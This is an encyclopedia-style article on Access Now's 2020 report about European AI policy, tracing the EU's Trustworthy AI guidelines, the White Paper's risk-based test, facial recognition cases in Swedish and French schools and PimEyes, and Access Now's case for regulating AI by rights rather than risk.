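# Access Now's 2020 report "Europe's approach to artificial intelligence: how AI strategy is evolving"

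## EU policy on artificial intelligence before the report, 2018 to early 2020

*Europe's approach to artificial intelligence: how AI strategy is evolving* is a report on European AI policy that the digital-rights group Access Now published on 7 December 2020. According to Access Now's press release, *For a truly “Trustworthy AI,” EU must protect rights and deliver benefits* (2020), the report covers the steps EU governments were taking to promote "Trustworthy AI" and what those steps meant for human rights. At the time, the EU had a strategy, voluntary guidelines and, since February 2020, a policy paper with options for a law, but it had no law specific to AI.

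### Access Now and its 2018 report

Access Now is a non-profit organisation that, by its own description, "defends and extends the digital rights of users at risk around the world". It gives users technical help, lobbies on policy, makes grants to grassroots groups, intervenes in legal cases and runs a conference called RightsCon. Its Europe policy manager, Fanny Hidvégi, sat on the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of 52 experts that advised the European Commission, the executive body that drafts EU laws. Access Now nevertheless criticised the group's two main publications of 2019. The Vodafone Institute, the telecoms company's think tank, supported the December 2020 report and the earlier study that it followed up.

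That earlier study, Access Now's *Mapping Regulatory Proposals for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, came out in November 2018. Cori Crider, an independent researcher, did much of the work. It covered the Commission, Europe's data protection authorities and the Council of Europe (a human-rights organisation separate from the EU), along with plans from France, Germany, the UK, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Finland and the Nordic-Baltic states as a group. Some of these governments had little to assess, and every entry in Spain's column of the final chart is "N/A". AlgorithmWatch, in *AccessNow maps regulatory proposals for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, thought it an important finding that many countries were still at an early stage and that some seemed to have no strategy.

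Access Now judged each strategy against ten principles and rights: transparency and accountability, privacy, freedom of conscience and expression, equality, due process, data protection, collective rights such as free elections, economic rights including the future of work, and the laws of war. A chart gave a 1 if the strategy did not address the right, a 2 if it mentioned the right but offered nothing concrete or only soft law (unenforceable guidance), and a 3 if it made a concrete or binding proposal. The scale favoured regulation, since even a good ethics code could earn no more than a 2. The EU's own strategy got a 3 for privacy, the right to a human decision-maker, and economic and social rights, but a 1 for free expression, due process, elections, collective data rights and armed conflict. Denmark's strategy got a 1 in all twelve rows of the chart.

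Access Now found that most of the strategies contained a great deal on ethics and much less on how present or future law might shape AI. This led to its best-known warning, that ethics could turn into "a smokescreen for an unregulated technical environment". Some of the experts it consulted took companies' interest in ethics as a good sign, while others found the word too ill-defined to be useful. Access Now did not reject ethics, but argued that it should supplement binding law rather than replace it.

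Access Now was also more cautious about legislation in 2018 than its later reputation might suggest. It warned against "knee-jerk lawmaking" and wanted regulators to judge every socially significant use of AI in its own context. Its summary of the study, *Mapping artificial intelligence strategies in Europe*, also called for a "consolidated approach" across the Union. But Access Now was already firm in wanting red lines, or legal bans on government uses of AI that harmed human rights.

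### The 2018 strategy and the 2019 guidelines

The European Commission set out its AI strategy on 25 April 2018, and much of it concerned investment. Its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) put AI investment in Europe at about €3.2 billion in 2016, compared with €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia. The Commission wanted to attract more than €20 billion a year to the EU over the following decade.

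The strategy promised less on law. According to Access Now's summary, the Commission pointed to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, without explaining how it would apply to AI in practice. The Commission assigned working groups to check the EU's rules on product liability and machinery, and promised ethics guidelines by the end of the year. It backed the use of AI in the justice system but did not discuss the risks of the AI that police forces were already using. Article 22 of the GDPR did give people some protection here by barring, with exceptions, fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

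In December 2018 the Commission and the member states added a Coordinated Plan, to run until 2027, with about 70 joint actions on research, investment, skills, data and international cooperation. Neither the strategy nor the plan imposed new legal duties on anyone who built or used AI.

The expert group presented the promised guidelines on 8 April 2019, after a first draft had drawn more than 500 comments. They introduced the EU's label "Trustworthy AI". According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), AI earns that label if it is lawful, ethical and robust, where "robust" covers both technical reliability and a system's social environment. The experts spelled this out in seven requirements:

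- human oversight, with people still able to make informed decisions of their own
- technical reliability and security
- respect for privacy and sound management of data
- transparency
- fairness, which includes avoiding bias and making systems accessible to people with disabilities
- benefit to society and care for the environment
- accountability for systems and their results

Under these voluntary requirements, developers would, for example, have a fallback plan for system failures, keep a system's decisions traceable, explain them in terms suited to the person concerned, tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, and make redress available when something went wrong. Developers could check their own systems against the requirements using an assessment list, which was also voluntary.

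More than 350 companies and other organisations tested the list in the second half of 2019. From their feedback, the European Commission concluded that existing legislation in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. The White Paper included all three as possible legal duties. The expert group issued the final version of the list in July 2020.

In a joint press release with the consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC, which also had seats in the expert group, Access Now (2019) backed the guidelines but stressed that they could "only be a first step". Hidvégi and her colleague Daniel Leufer explained why in Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI*. They liked the decision to derive the ethical principles from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, because it would make a later move to binding rules easier. They objected to the make-up of the expert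 group, where business representatives held a majority and civil society had only a handful of seats. They also objected that the guidelines made lawfulness the first component of Trustworthy AI but did not tell developers which laws applied to AI or where those laws had gaps. Hidvégi and Leufer asked the Commission to identify these laws and gaps, and to say what Europe's red lines were.

Relations had cooled by 26 June 2019, when the expert group published its policy and investment recommendations. In a statement titled *European Union*, Access Now complained that the recommendations' overriding aim was to get as much AI as possible into use in government and business as soon as possible. "What we need now is not more AI uptake across all sectors in Europe", Hidvégi said, calling for safeguards, red lines and enforcement. Access Now did welcome the experts' requests that the Commission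 ban mass-scale scoring of citizens, limit the use of biometrics more strongly and develop criteria for red lines. The Commission was free to ignore the recommendations.

### The White Paper's test for high risk

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had promised a coordinated European approach to the human and ethical implications of AI. On 19 February 2020 the Commission published the White Paper, setting out options for a future law and asking for comments. A short part on an "ecosystem of excellence" dealt with funding, research and skills. Most of the document dealt with regulation, under the heading "ecosystem of trust". The paper did not cover military AI.

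The European Commission wanted rules that worked without placing a disproportionate burden on business, especially small firms, so it believed it "should follow a risk-based approach", in which the legal duties on a system depend on how much risk regulators judge it to pose. Access Now came to favour a rights-based approach instead, in which the law starts from people's rights and its basic duties apply whatever the level of risk.

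The White Paper divided AI applications into only two categories, high-risk and not high-risk, whereas Germany's Data Ethics Commission had proposed five levels, from no regulation to a complete ban. To count as high-risk, an application had to meet two criteria. First, it had to be in a sector where "significant risks can be expected to occur". The future law would list these sectors exhaustively, with periodic reviews, and the Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector such as asylum, border control, the courts and social security. Second, the application had to be "used in such a manner that significant risks are likely to arise". Signs of this were legal or similarly significant effects on someone's rights, a risk of injury, death or significant damage, or effects that people could not reasonably avoid.

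The criteria were cumulative, meaning that a system had to meet both. The Commission gave the example of appointment scheduling in a hospital. Healthcare is a risky sector, but a flaw in the booking software will not normally endanger anyone, so the new duties would not apply. A risky use could also be exempt if its sector was not listed. Finance was not among the Commission's examples, so software that decides who gets a mortgage could be exempt unless legislators added finance to the list.

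The Commission recognised part of this problem and provided for "exceptional instances" in which a use would be high-risk whatever the sector. Its two examples were AI used in recruitment and in situations affecting workers' rights, and remote biometric identification together with "other intrusive surveillance technologies". It defined remote biometric identification as establishing the identities of many people at a distance, in a public space and on a continuous basis, by checking their faces or other bodily data against a database. This excludes authentication, such as unlocking a phone with one's own face. The Commission left room for further exceptions to protect consumers.

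Another weakness was that both criteria depend on the word "significant". The think tank cep argued in *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the definition was too imprecise to give legal certainty until the Commission clarified when a risk is significant. The think tank did approve of limiting mandatory rules to high-risk systems.

### Duties for some systems, a label for the rest

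For a high-risk system, the European Commission proposed duties along these lines:

- Training data broad enough to cover dangerous situations, and representative enough (by gender and ethnicity, for instance) to avoid unlawful discrimination.
- Records of the data and of the methods used to program, train and test the system, so that authorities could trace a bad decision back to its source. In some cases developers would have to keep the data sets too.
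- Clear information on what the system is for, how accurate it should be and under what conditions it works, plus notice to people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.
- Accuracy, reproducible results and resistance to attack.
- Human oversight, in a form that suits the use. A person might have to approve a refusal of social security benefits before it took effect, for example, while for a refused credit card a review afterwards could be enough.

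A "prior conformity assessment" would check compliance with at least some of these duties before the system went on the market, much as EU law already required for many other products. It could include tests of the algorithm and the training data, and systems that keep learning in use might need repeated checks. Each duty would fall on the developer or the organisation using the system, depending on which was better placed to deal with the risk. Companies based outside the EU would also have to comply if they offered products or services in the EU.

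All other AI would face no new mandatory requirements, though it would remain "entirely subject to already existing EU-rules", including the GDPR and anti-discrimination law. The Commission suggested a voluntary quality label for these systems. A company could earn the label by meeting the high-risk requirements, or a similar set, which would become binding once the company used it.

### The facial recognition moratorium

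An early draft of the White Paper, dated December 2019 and reported in the press in January 2020, had gone further on facial recognition. According to a passage quoted in Eurasia Review's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’*, a future law could prohibit public and private bodies from using facial recognition in public spaces for a fixed period, "e.g. 3–5 years", while experts worked out how to assess the technology's effects and manage its risks. Even then the Commission was hesitant. Samsel (2020) reported in *European Union Contemplates Banning Facial Recognition For Three To Five Years* that the draft described a ban as a "far-reaching measure" that might hold back the technology's development.

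The next draft, according to Agence Europe, dropped its discussion of a moratorium and a set of specific obligations for public administrations. By mid-February, The Irish Times reported in *EU backs away from call for blanket ban on facial recognition tech*, the Commission intended to leave any ban to the member states. Reich, in *EU Commission Embraces Remote Facial Recognition?*, quoted Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital policy, as saying that the paper's message would be "let's pause and figure out" whether any circumstances justified the technology. But she also said that the Commission would propose no EU-level measure for now, so police forces and companies did not have to pause.

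In the final text, the European Commission restated existing law, under which such identification is lawful only if it is "duly justified, proportionate and subject to adequate safeguards". It also promised a Europe-wide debate on which circumstances, "if any", might justify using the technology in public places. Diego Naranjo of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, urged the EU to prevent the deployment of mass surveillance and identification technologies whose effects on people it did not yet fully understand. His comments appeared in a report relayed by Statewatch in *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition*.

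The Commission invited comments on the White Paper, with an initial deadline of 19 May 2020. Access Now replied in June and rejected risk as the starting point for the law.

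## What the December 2020 report found

Access Now based the report on roundtable discussions and interviews with government representatives, companies, civil society organisations and academics. They spoke under the Chatham House rule, which lets anyone present use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The findings below come from Access Now's two summaries of the results, a "report snapshot" and a press release. The snapshot lists Hidvégi and Leufer as contacts but names no authors.

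The rule lets officials voice doubts in private that a ministry would never publish. But readers cannot check who said what, and Access Now did not state in the snapshot how many people took part, which countries they came from or how it had picked them. "Most stakeholders" therefore means most of the people Access Now talked to, which is not a survey result. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, was more specific about its own AI report that month, which drew on more than 100 interviews with organisations already using AI and on real uses in Estonia, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Spain.

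Vodafone, whose think tank supported the report, had a stake in the subject. In *AI in Context*, a set of Vodafone slides, Felton (2020) presented the company as both a provider and a user of AI and argued for a focus on high-risk areas. Access Now's conclusions were far closer to civil society's views than to those of business, so there is little sign that the money shaped the findings. A bigger worry is that Access Now ran the discussions while campaigning on the same questions, and several of the findings match what it had argued since 2018.

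### The spread of "Trustworthy AI"

Access Now found that governments inside and outside the EU were adopting the idea of "Trustworthy AI", and that the EU's approach had significantly influenced many of their strategies. It saw the same influence in the principles of companies, standards bodies and international institutions. The label gave the EU a distinct position in what politicians often described as a race. Access Now contrasted the EU's approach with that of the United States, where venture capital drove development with few restraints, and that of China, where the state directed AI as part of its industrial policy.

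Access Now did not explain in the snapshot how it had traced other governments' strategies back to the EU, and influence is harder to establish than a shared vocabulary. It was more convincing when it reported that people still disagreed about what "trustworthy" meant in practice. In its press release, Access Now added that in many cases theory had yet to turn into practice.

Other reviews from 2020 were based on published strategies, which were far more numerous by then than when Access Now made its first study. *European Strategy on AI*, an analysis of investment plans from the summer of 2020, reported that 23 of the 27 EU members had a strategy. It covered only 15 of them, leaving out drafts, action plans and anything not available in English. *Human-Centred AI in the EU*, edited by Larsson, Ingram Bogusz and Andersson Schwarz (2020), is devoted to trustworthiness as a strategic priority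 in the member states, which suggests that the label had become widely used.

The closest comparison on human rights is Global Partners Digital's worldwide review, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* (2020). It counted more than 25 states and regional organisations that had published strategies since 2017, and developed a tool for assessing how the strategies dealt with human rights. Stanford University's AI institute summarised the result in *Governments Aren't Yet Serious About AI's Risk to Human Rights* (2020), saying that most governments paid lip service to civil liberties. That agrees with what Access Now heard in its roundtables. But a strategy states intentions, so a review of strategies can show that governments promised little on rights, not how they used AI.

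### From ethics to human rights

Two years after Access Now warned that ethics could become a "smokescreen", it found that opinion had moved in its direction. More stakeholders accepted that voluntary principles would not protect people from the effects of AI, so more wanted international human rights law to govern it, and more wanted bans on uses such as remote biometric identification. Roundtable participants "generally acknowledged" that an ethics-based approach to facial recognition would let each state interpret the principles as it saw fit, leaving millions of people exposed to violations with little or no recourse. Some also warned of "ethics-washing", in which the EU would end up fostering dangerous applications under cover of an ethical or trustworthy approach.

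Events that autumn support this finding only in part. On 21 October 2020 Germany, then holding the presidency of the Council of the EU, published conclusions on AI and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. According to Wahl (2020), in *German Council Presidency Conclusion on Fundamental Rights and AI*, the conclusions treated human oversight and transparency as essential. But a day earlier the European Parliament had adopted a report on the "ethical aspects" of AI. The vote disappointed Chander and Jakubowska, who had thought the debate had "finally shifted from ethics to fundamental rights". In *Attention EU regulators*, a joint analysis by Access Now and European Digital Rights, they complained that Parliament had drawn no red lines and had treated discrimination as something developers could fix by "de-biasing" their data.

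The contrast between ethics and law was also less sharp than Access Now suggested. Parliament's report had ethics in its title, but it recommended that developers and deployers of high-risk technologies give public authorities documentation on the technologies' design and use, including source code "when strictly necessary".

### Facial recognition in schools and online

Access Now accused some national and local authorities of an "act now, ask questions later" approach to facial recognition. It argued that they were testing systems on the public without prior debate or guarantees of legality, transparency or accountability. It gave three examples: schools in Sweden, schools in France and the face search engine PimEyes. It said that in each case journalists had drawn attention to the threat and authorities had intervened, and it asked what would have happened otherwise.

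The Swedish case fits this description well. A high school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, tested facial recognition to take attendance. Cameras filmed students as they entered the classroom, and software from the Finnish company Tieto compared the images with faces already on file. The trial covered 22 students over three weeks, according to Investigate Europe's *Blocked in Europe, deployed abroad*. The Swedish data protection authority learned of the trial from the media. In August 2019 it fined the municipality 200,000 kronor (about €20,000), its first fine under the GDPR, as it announced in *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019). The maximum for a public authority was 10 million kronor.

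The school had relied on consent. According to Access Now's *In the EU, facial recognition in schools gets an F*, the regulator did not accept that students could freely refuse, because they depend on their school for grades and future opportunities. The regulator also found that the school could take attendance by less intrusive means, and that the project's managers had not made a proper impact assessment, which should have led them to consult the regulator beforehand.

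In France, the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur authorised a facial recognition trial on 14 December 2018 at two high schools, Les Eucalyptus in Nice and Ampère in Marseille. Cisco supplied the equipment for free. About 100 volunteers were to pass through a facial recognition gate, according to *Caméras biométriques dans des lycées de la région PACA*, a question from Mélenchon, a member of parliament, to the interior minister. Campaign groups, teachers' unions and parents objected, and the region asked the data protection authority, the CNIL, for its opinion. In October 2019 the CNIL replied that the system was neither necessary nor proportionate, given that most of the pupils were minors and the aim was only to make entry smoother and safer. A court in Marseille then annulled the region's decision because, according to Statewatch's *First Success Against Facial Recognition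 in France*, only the schools had the power to authorise such a system and the pupils' consent did not meet the GDPR's standard.

Access Now wrote in the snapshot that authorities had "implemented" facial recognition in the French schools, but it is doubtful that the gates ever operated. MLex described a year-long test in *Facial-recognition trial conducted in French schools breaches data protection rules, CNIL says* (2019). On the same day, AFP reported in *La Cnil s'oppose à la reconnaissance faciale à l'entrée des lycées* (2019) that the schools were still waiting for the CNIL's approval. AFP also reported that the schools wished to try the system, which fits its version better. If AFP is right, French opponents raised their questions before the technology was used on pupils, though only because they campaigned to do so. The government's minister for digital affairs, Cédric O, held instead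 that French industry needed facial recognition experiments and that democratic debate could come afterwards.

PimEyes was a different kind of case because a private company ran it. Anyone could upload a photograph and find other pictures of the same face online. The figure of 900 million faces that Access Now cited came from the company's own website, but Laufer and Meineck tested the service themselves for *A Polish company is abolishing our anonymity*, an investigation for the news site netzpolitik.org. They took screenshots of 94 members of the German parliament from its television channel, many showing the face from the side, and shrank the heads to the size of stamps. PimEyes returned more than 2,500 links in less than five minutes and found other photographs of the right person for 93 of the 94 members.

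PimEyes's founders argued that the GDPR did not prevent them from operating, because the site attached no names to faces and users were supposed to upload only photos of themselves. But the site had recently suggested searching for celebrities, and paying customers could set alerts for up to 25 faces. Stefan Brink, the data protection commissioner of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, said the company needed the express consent of everyone in its database.

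The snapshot's statement that authorities had intervened is weakest in the case of PimEyes. When Laufer and Meineck published, the Polish regulator had not answered their questions, and Germany's federal commissioner had promised only to contact it. Brink's office went further in *Gesichtserkennung in Europa aussetzen!* (2020), calling for Europe to suspend facial recognition, but the appeal did not bind the company. In 2025 PimEyes was still in business and preparing to search billions of online videos, according to Biometric Update's *Pimeyes' new tool will be able to search billions of faces*.

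Access Now took the three cases as proof that the EU needed a rights-based law on AI. The school cases also support a more modest conclusion, because regulators stopped both projects with existing law. Access Now had noted in 2019 that the GDPR offered useful safeguards. Judging by Skellefteå and PimEyes, the GDPR lacked a reliable way for regulators to learn of a system before people began using it, and quick enforcement across borders.

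### Agreement on transparency

Participants agreed most about transparency. Some wanted it in order to make AI trustworthy, and others because nobody can oversee a system without information about it. People from a wide range of organisations, including companies that make and sell AI and bodies that oversee it, told Access Now that more openness about how AI is trained, bought and used would help their own work.

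Most also supported public registers of the AI systems that governments use, which Access Now and AlgorithmWatch were already advocating. Some participants doubted that transparency was useful or would lead to trust. That doubt is reasonable, since a register could just as easily give people grounds for distrust. But Access Now mainly wanted registers to let outsiders judge whether a system was legitimate and whether it might discriminate.

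The press release doesn't clearly separate what participants said from what Access Now wanted. Under "key findings", it states that a mandatory register of automated decisions in the public sector "is a must". The snapshot reports only that most stakeholders supported the idea of registers, without specifying how many wanted them to be compulsory. Agreement on transparency in general also didn't settle who should receive the information. Parliament wanted developers to give documents to the authorities, while a register would be open to everyone.

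### Disagreement over the law

According to Access Now, most stakeholders wanted the EU to intervene on AI, although some feared over-regulation. Stakeholders disagreed about how far the intervention should go and whether it would work. Civil society groups in particular wanted binding obligations and EU-wide bans on certain applications, while some governments had called for "light-touch" rules.

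Business representatives supported the White Paper's risk-based division of applications into low-risk and high-risk, but they wanted self-assessment and incentives, with no obligations before a system went on the market. These terms removed much of the approach's force, because the Commission's main reason for identifying high-risk systems was to impose such obligations on them. The employers' federation BusinessEurope was more guarded in public. In *AI* (2020), it asked policymakers to keep Europe's excellence in AI in mind when pursuing trust, and to remember that the technologies were at an early stage.

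Access Now concluded that governments still lacked the political will to prevent human rights violations. The report does not name the officials whose remarks it includes, but many governments had stated their position publicly two months earlier. In June 2020 the D9+, a group of EU countries that included Denmark, had announced in *Responsible AI enabling the economy towards a post COVID-19 world* (2020) that its members would work with other states on a joint position. On 8 October *Politico* reported that 14 states had sent the Commission a paper against over-regulating AI. Denmark led the initiative, and ministers from Belgium, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France (Cédric O), Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden also signed.

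In the paper, *Innovative and Trustworthy AI*, the 14 states backed a risk-based approach and a single set of rules for the EU market. They wanted the Commission to first examine existing law and then legislate only for specific risks it did not cover. They said high-risk AI should be "the exception rather than the rule", and objected to judging risk solely by sector and application because this would probably put too many systems in the high-risk category and would become outdated quickly as new uses appeared. They wanted regulators to consider both how much harm a system could do and how likely that harm was.

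For the rest, the ministers favoured soft law, such as self-regulation, technical standards and a voluntary European label. Besides their legal reasons, they argued that customers would not use technology they distrusted, so a label would reward companies that did more than the law required and give European firms an advantage over foreign competitors.

The 14 states accepted new legislation where existing law fell short, so Chander and Jakubowska were not quite fair to call this a "strong anti-regulation position". The Danish Government had said much the same in its reply to the White Paper, naming discriminatory decisions and irreversible injuries among the serious risks that a new EU law should address. The dispute was over how many systems the law should cover and who should have to prove that a system was dangerous.

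Chander and Jakubowska agreed that regulators needed an objective method for identifying risks, but argued that its purpose should be to protect people's rights, not to keep the high-risk category small. They also doubted that companies would become trustworthy without any of the "barriers and requirements" that the ministers wanted to avoid.

Their best argument was about who should bear the burden of proof. Under existing law, people who believe a system has violated their rights generally have to show how it harmed them. Chander and Jakubowska gave the example of someone who stays away from a protest because the city uses live facial recognition. That person has lost some freedom but would struggle to quantify the loss, and a method that multiplies harm by likelihood could easily miss it. They wanted developers and deployers to have to show instead, through a human rights impact assessment,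 that their system was safe for people's rights. This duty would apply to every use of AI in every sector, so it would not depend on a list of risky sectors.

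## Access Now's argument for regulating by rights rather than by risk

The idea that developers and deployers should have to prove their systems safe for people's rights was already central to Access Now's *Submission to the Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (June 2020), which set out a complete alternative to the Commission's plan. In February 2021, two months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Hidvégi, Leufer and their Access Now colleague Estelle Massé defended that alternative in a short article, *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*. The article is less detailed than the submission but contains most of the argument against regulating by risk.

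### Objections to starting from risk

In the submission, Access Now began with the Commission's motive. The White Paper described lack of trust as "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI", which Access Now called a "complete reversal of priorities". In Access Now's reading, the Commission was willing to make AI trustworthy because that would help it spread. Access Now wanted the law to prevent harm, and public bodies to compare AI with other solutions before buying it. This objection explains why Access Now distrusted the Commission, but it doesn't show that the Commission's test was wrong, because a lawmaker with commercial motives can still write strict rules.

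In the article, Access Now also objected that the Commission's approach would give companies a conflict of interest. It accepted that risk assessment is useful when a company evaluates its own operational risks. Under the Commission's approach, it argued, companies would weigh those risks against other people's fundamental rights, and would have an interest in playing down the danger so that they could sell their products. The White Paper did limit companies' discretion, since the law would list the risky sectors. But the developer would often still be the first to judge whether a particular use was likely to cause significant risks.

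In the article, Access Now also warned that a dangerous application wrongly classed as low-risk would escape oversight. Its submission had given a precedent from the GDPR, under which the organisation that controls the data decides for itself whether the risk is high enough to require an impact assessment. The school in Skellefteå, whose managers never made a proper assessment, shows what can go wrong. Such mistakes are also hard to discover, because a harmful system in the low-risk category produces none of the paperwork that might expose the error. The opposite mistake is easier to notice, since a company will complain if its harmless system is classed as high-risk.

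Finally, Access Now held that no safeguard could make some uses acceptable. In the article, it called remote biometric identification, gender "detection" and other forms of behavioural prediction "fundamentally incompatible" with human rights. Even calling these uses high-risk would be misleading, because it implies that the right precautions could lower the risk. This argument is persuasive for mass surveillance. The White Paper would have required high-risk systems to be accurate, but more accurate facial recognition makes it easier to track everyone in a public square.

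### Bans and the test for them

Access Now's own scheme therefore started with bans. In the submission, Access Now proposed to ban a use where mitigation "is not enough" and no remedy or other safeguard "could fix the problem". It wanted legislators to develop the criteria from necessity and proportionality, the standard by which European courts judge limits on rights. It listed eight uses to ban:

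- indiscriminate biometric surveillance, and biometric capture and processing, in public spaces or through wearable devices
- AI as the sole basis for decisions on essential public services, such as social security, policing and migration control
- AI that claims to identify emotion, mood, behaviour or sensitive traits such as race, gender and disability in the delivery of essential services
- predictions of behaviour that significantly affect people and draw on their past conduct, group membership or other characteristics, as in predictive policing
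- AI at national borders, or tests of AI on marginalised groups such as undocumented migrants
- autonomous lethal weapons and other systems that pick targets for lethal force
- general-purpose scoring of citizens or residents
- applications with flawed scientific premises, such as inferring emotion or sexual orientation from a face

Some of this wording goes well beyond the test. A bank that uses someone's repayment record to predict whether they will repay a loan is making a behavioural prediction with a significant effect, but safeguards such as a right to correct the record can help. Taken literally, the ban on AI at borders would cover translation software. Access Now had more support for the principle of red lines than for its full list. By the time of the article, 61 other European civil society organisations had joined it in asking for red lines, most urgently on biometric mass surveillance.

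### Emotion recognition and the border lie detector

The case for the last ban on the list, on emotion recognition, depends on science as well as rights. Emotion recognition software typically films a face, classifies its expression and infers a feeling from it. But a person whose expression is correctly classified as a scowl may not be angry. Access Now cited a 2019 review in which the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues examined the evidence for the "common view" that faces reveal emotions in this way. They concluded that "the science of emotion is ill-equipped to support any of these initiatives", referring to technology companies' attempts to read emotions automatically.

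The EU had nevertheless funded such work through Horizon 2020, its research programme. One project, SEWA, aimed to recommend advertisements based on viewers' sentiments. Another, iBorderCTRL, cost €4.5 million and was meant to detect lies at the EU's borders. Travellers would answer 13 questions in front of a webcam while software analysed their micro-expressions (very small facial movements) for signs of deception. Access Now objected that lie detection has little scientific support and that micro-expression analysis is just as doubtful. It also criticised the Commission for withholding an ethics report on the project as "commercial information".

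Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, generalise this objection. A system needs "construct validity", meaning evidence that it measures what it claims to measure, and good predictive scores cannot replace that evidence. They also argue that a benefit should count in a proportionality test only as far as evidence supports the inference behind it. On this view, if iBorderCTRL cannot detect lies, it provides no gain in border security to weigh against travellers' privacy.

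This is a strong but conditional argument against the lie detector, because better science could in principle remove the objection. Greater accuracy would not answer Access Now's objection to mass surveillance, so its test for a ban, that nothing could fix the problem, fits surveillance better than bad science.

### Assessments, registers and centres of expertise

The Council of Europe had recommended human rights impact assessments for high-risk systems. In its submission, Access Now extended this recommendation to every public or private system that was not banned, noting that an assessment might find no risk to mitigate.

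The assessment would have to be verifiable, and the organisation would update it while the system was in use. People affected by the system could contest the result. The organisation would publish as much as possible and put any real secrets in an appendix for regulators. Public bodies would also have to show that their use of AI was necessary and proportionate, and tell people when AI had significantly informed a decision about them.

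Risk would be considered only after that. The safeguards would depend on what the assessment found, so a system with serious effects would face stricter conditions than one with minor effects. Access Now opposed rigidly dividing systems into high and low risk at this stage too.

Public bodies would have to enter all their AI and ADM systems in the public registers, stating each system's purpose, its logic and who developed it. Private organisations would have to do so only for systems with a "significant effect" on a person, a group or society. The word "significant" had made the White Paper's test so imprecise, but Access Now suggested some criteria for judging it: the effect on people's life chances, the number of people concerned, and whether the system relied on correlation or causation.

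National centres of expertise would advise governments, companies and regulators, and help small firms with assessments and registration. They would have no regulatory powers. Complaints and investigations would stay with existing bodies such as data protection authorities, which Access Now considered short of money and technical knowledge.

### An illustration: the shop screen that guesses gender

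A clothes shop could use a camera and software to guess whether each person who approaches an advertising screen is a man or a woman, and then show a matching advertisement. The shop is hypothetical, but Access Now used gender recognition in the article as an example of a technology that people usually consider trivial. It said such systems systematically discriminate against trans and gender non-conforming people by misgendering them.

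Under the White Paper, the screen would almost certainly not count as high-risk. Retail was not among the Commission's examples of risky sectors, and a badly chosen advertisement has no legal effect and injures nobody. The exception for remote biometric identification would not apply either, because the software sorts faces into two groups without checking them against a database of identities. Unless regulators treated the screen as one of the "other intrusive surveillance technologies", the shop would have no new duties, though it would still have to obey the GDPR.

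Under Access Now's scheme, whether the clothes shop could keep its screen depends on which document one follows. In its June 2020 submission, Access Now wanted to ban gender guessing in essential services, which would not cover a clothes shop. The ban on biometric capture in public spaces might still apply, if a shop counts as a public space and a camera that stores nothing counts as surveillance. *Trust and excellence*, Access Now's public summary of the submission, did not include gender even among its examples of sensitive traits. By February 2021, Access Now regarded gender "detection" as incompatible with human rights in any setting, so the shop would have to remove the screen.

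If no ban applied, the shop or its supplier would have to assess the screen before switching it on. They would have to consider the customers the software misgenders, and might conclude that showing everyone the same advertisements would work nearly as well. They would publish the assessment, and customers could challenge it. The screen would probably not be listed on the public register, since its effects are unlikely to count as significant.

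Access Now's scheme is better here in one respect, because it makes someone consider the misgendered customer. But it also requires even an advertising screen to have a public document that people can contest.

### Whether the GDPR supports the argument

Both sides claimed the GDPR as a precedent. In the article, Access Now argued that the GDPR is "not fundamentally a risk-based law". It quoted the EU's data protection authorities, who had stated while the law was being negotiated that people's rights apply "regardless of the level of the risks" they face from the processing. The authorities accepted scaling compliance work to the level of risk, but not treating risk as a substitute for rights.

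The text of the GDPR supports this up to a point. People have rights to see, correct and erase their data whether or not the processing is risky. But Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point to articles of the GDPR that refer to the likelihood and severity of risks, including those on an organisation's general responsibilities and on security. Organisations must carry out an impact assessment only when a high risk is likely. Vargas and De Gregorio (2026), in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, credit the GDPR with opening the way for the risk-based approach in later EU digital laws. The GDPR is therefore a good precedent for basic rights that do not depend on risk, but not for assessing every system. Access Now wanted to go further than the GDPR on assessments because it thought the GDPR had left a loophole.

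After the EU adopted the risk-based AI Act in 2024, Leufer and Hidvégi (2024) argued in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* that the Act had moved away from the GDPR's rights-based approach and that this weakened its protection of human rights. Leufer worked for Access Now and Hidvégi had only just left, so their article develops the organisation's position and is not independent support for it.

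Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, argue that the EU never had a rights-based approach to move away from. In their view, rights in both the GDPR and the AI Act work as tools for managing risk and balancing interests, and the EU's real aim is stability, a concern they trace to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. If they are right, the GDPR, which Access Now took as its model, was itself the kind of risk-based law that Access Now opposed.

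But centuries of European diplomacy are weak evidence about a 2016 data protection law, and lawmakers' motives do not determine what people can do with a law. Someone can invoke the right to erasure whether its drafters cared about dignity or stability. Mei and Sag themselves describe the GDPR's enforcement as more than symbolic, citing the CNIL's €50 million fine against Google.

### "Non-negotiable" rights and proportionate limits

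In the article, Access Now wrote that rights are "non-negotiable" and that nobody can put them "in a balance with companies' interests". EU law is more flexible. Article 52 of the Charter allows a law to limit rights if the limits respect the essence of the right and are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The Charter also protects the freedom to conduct a business, so courts sometimes weigh a company's interests against a person's privacy.

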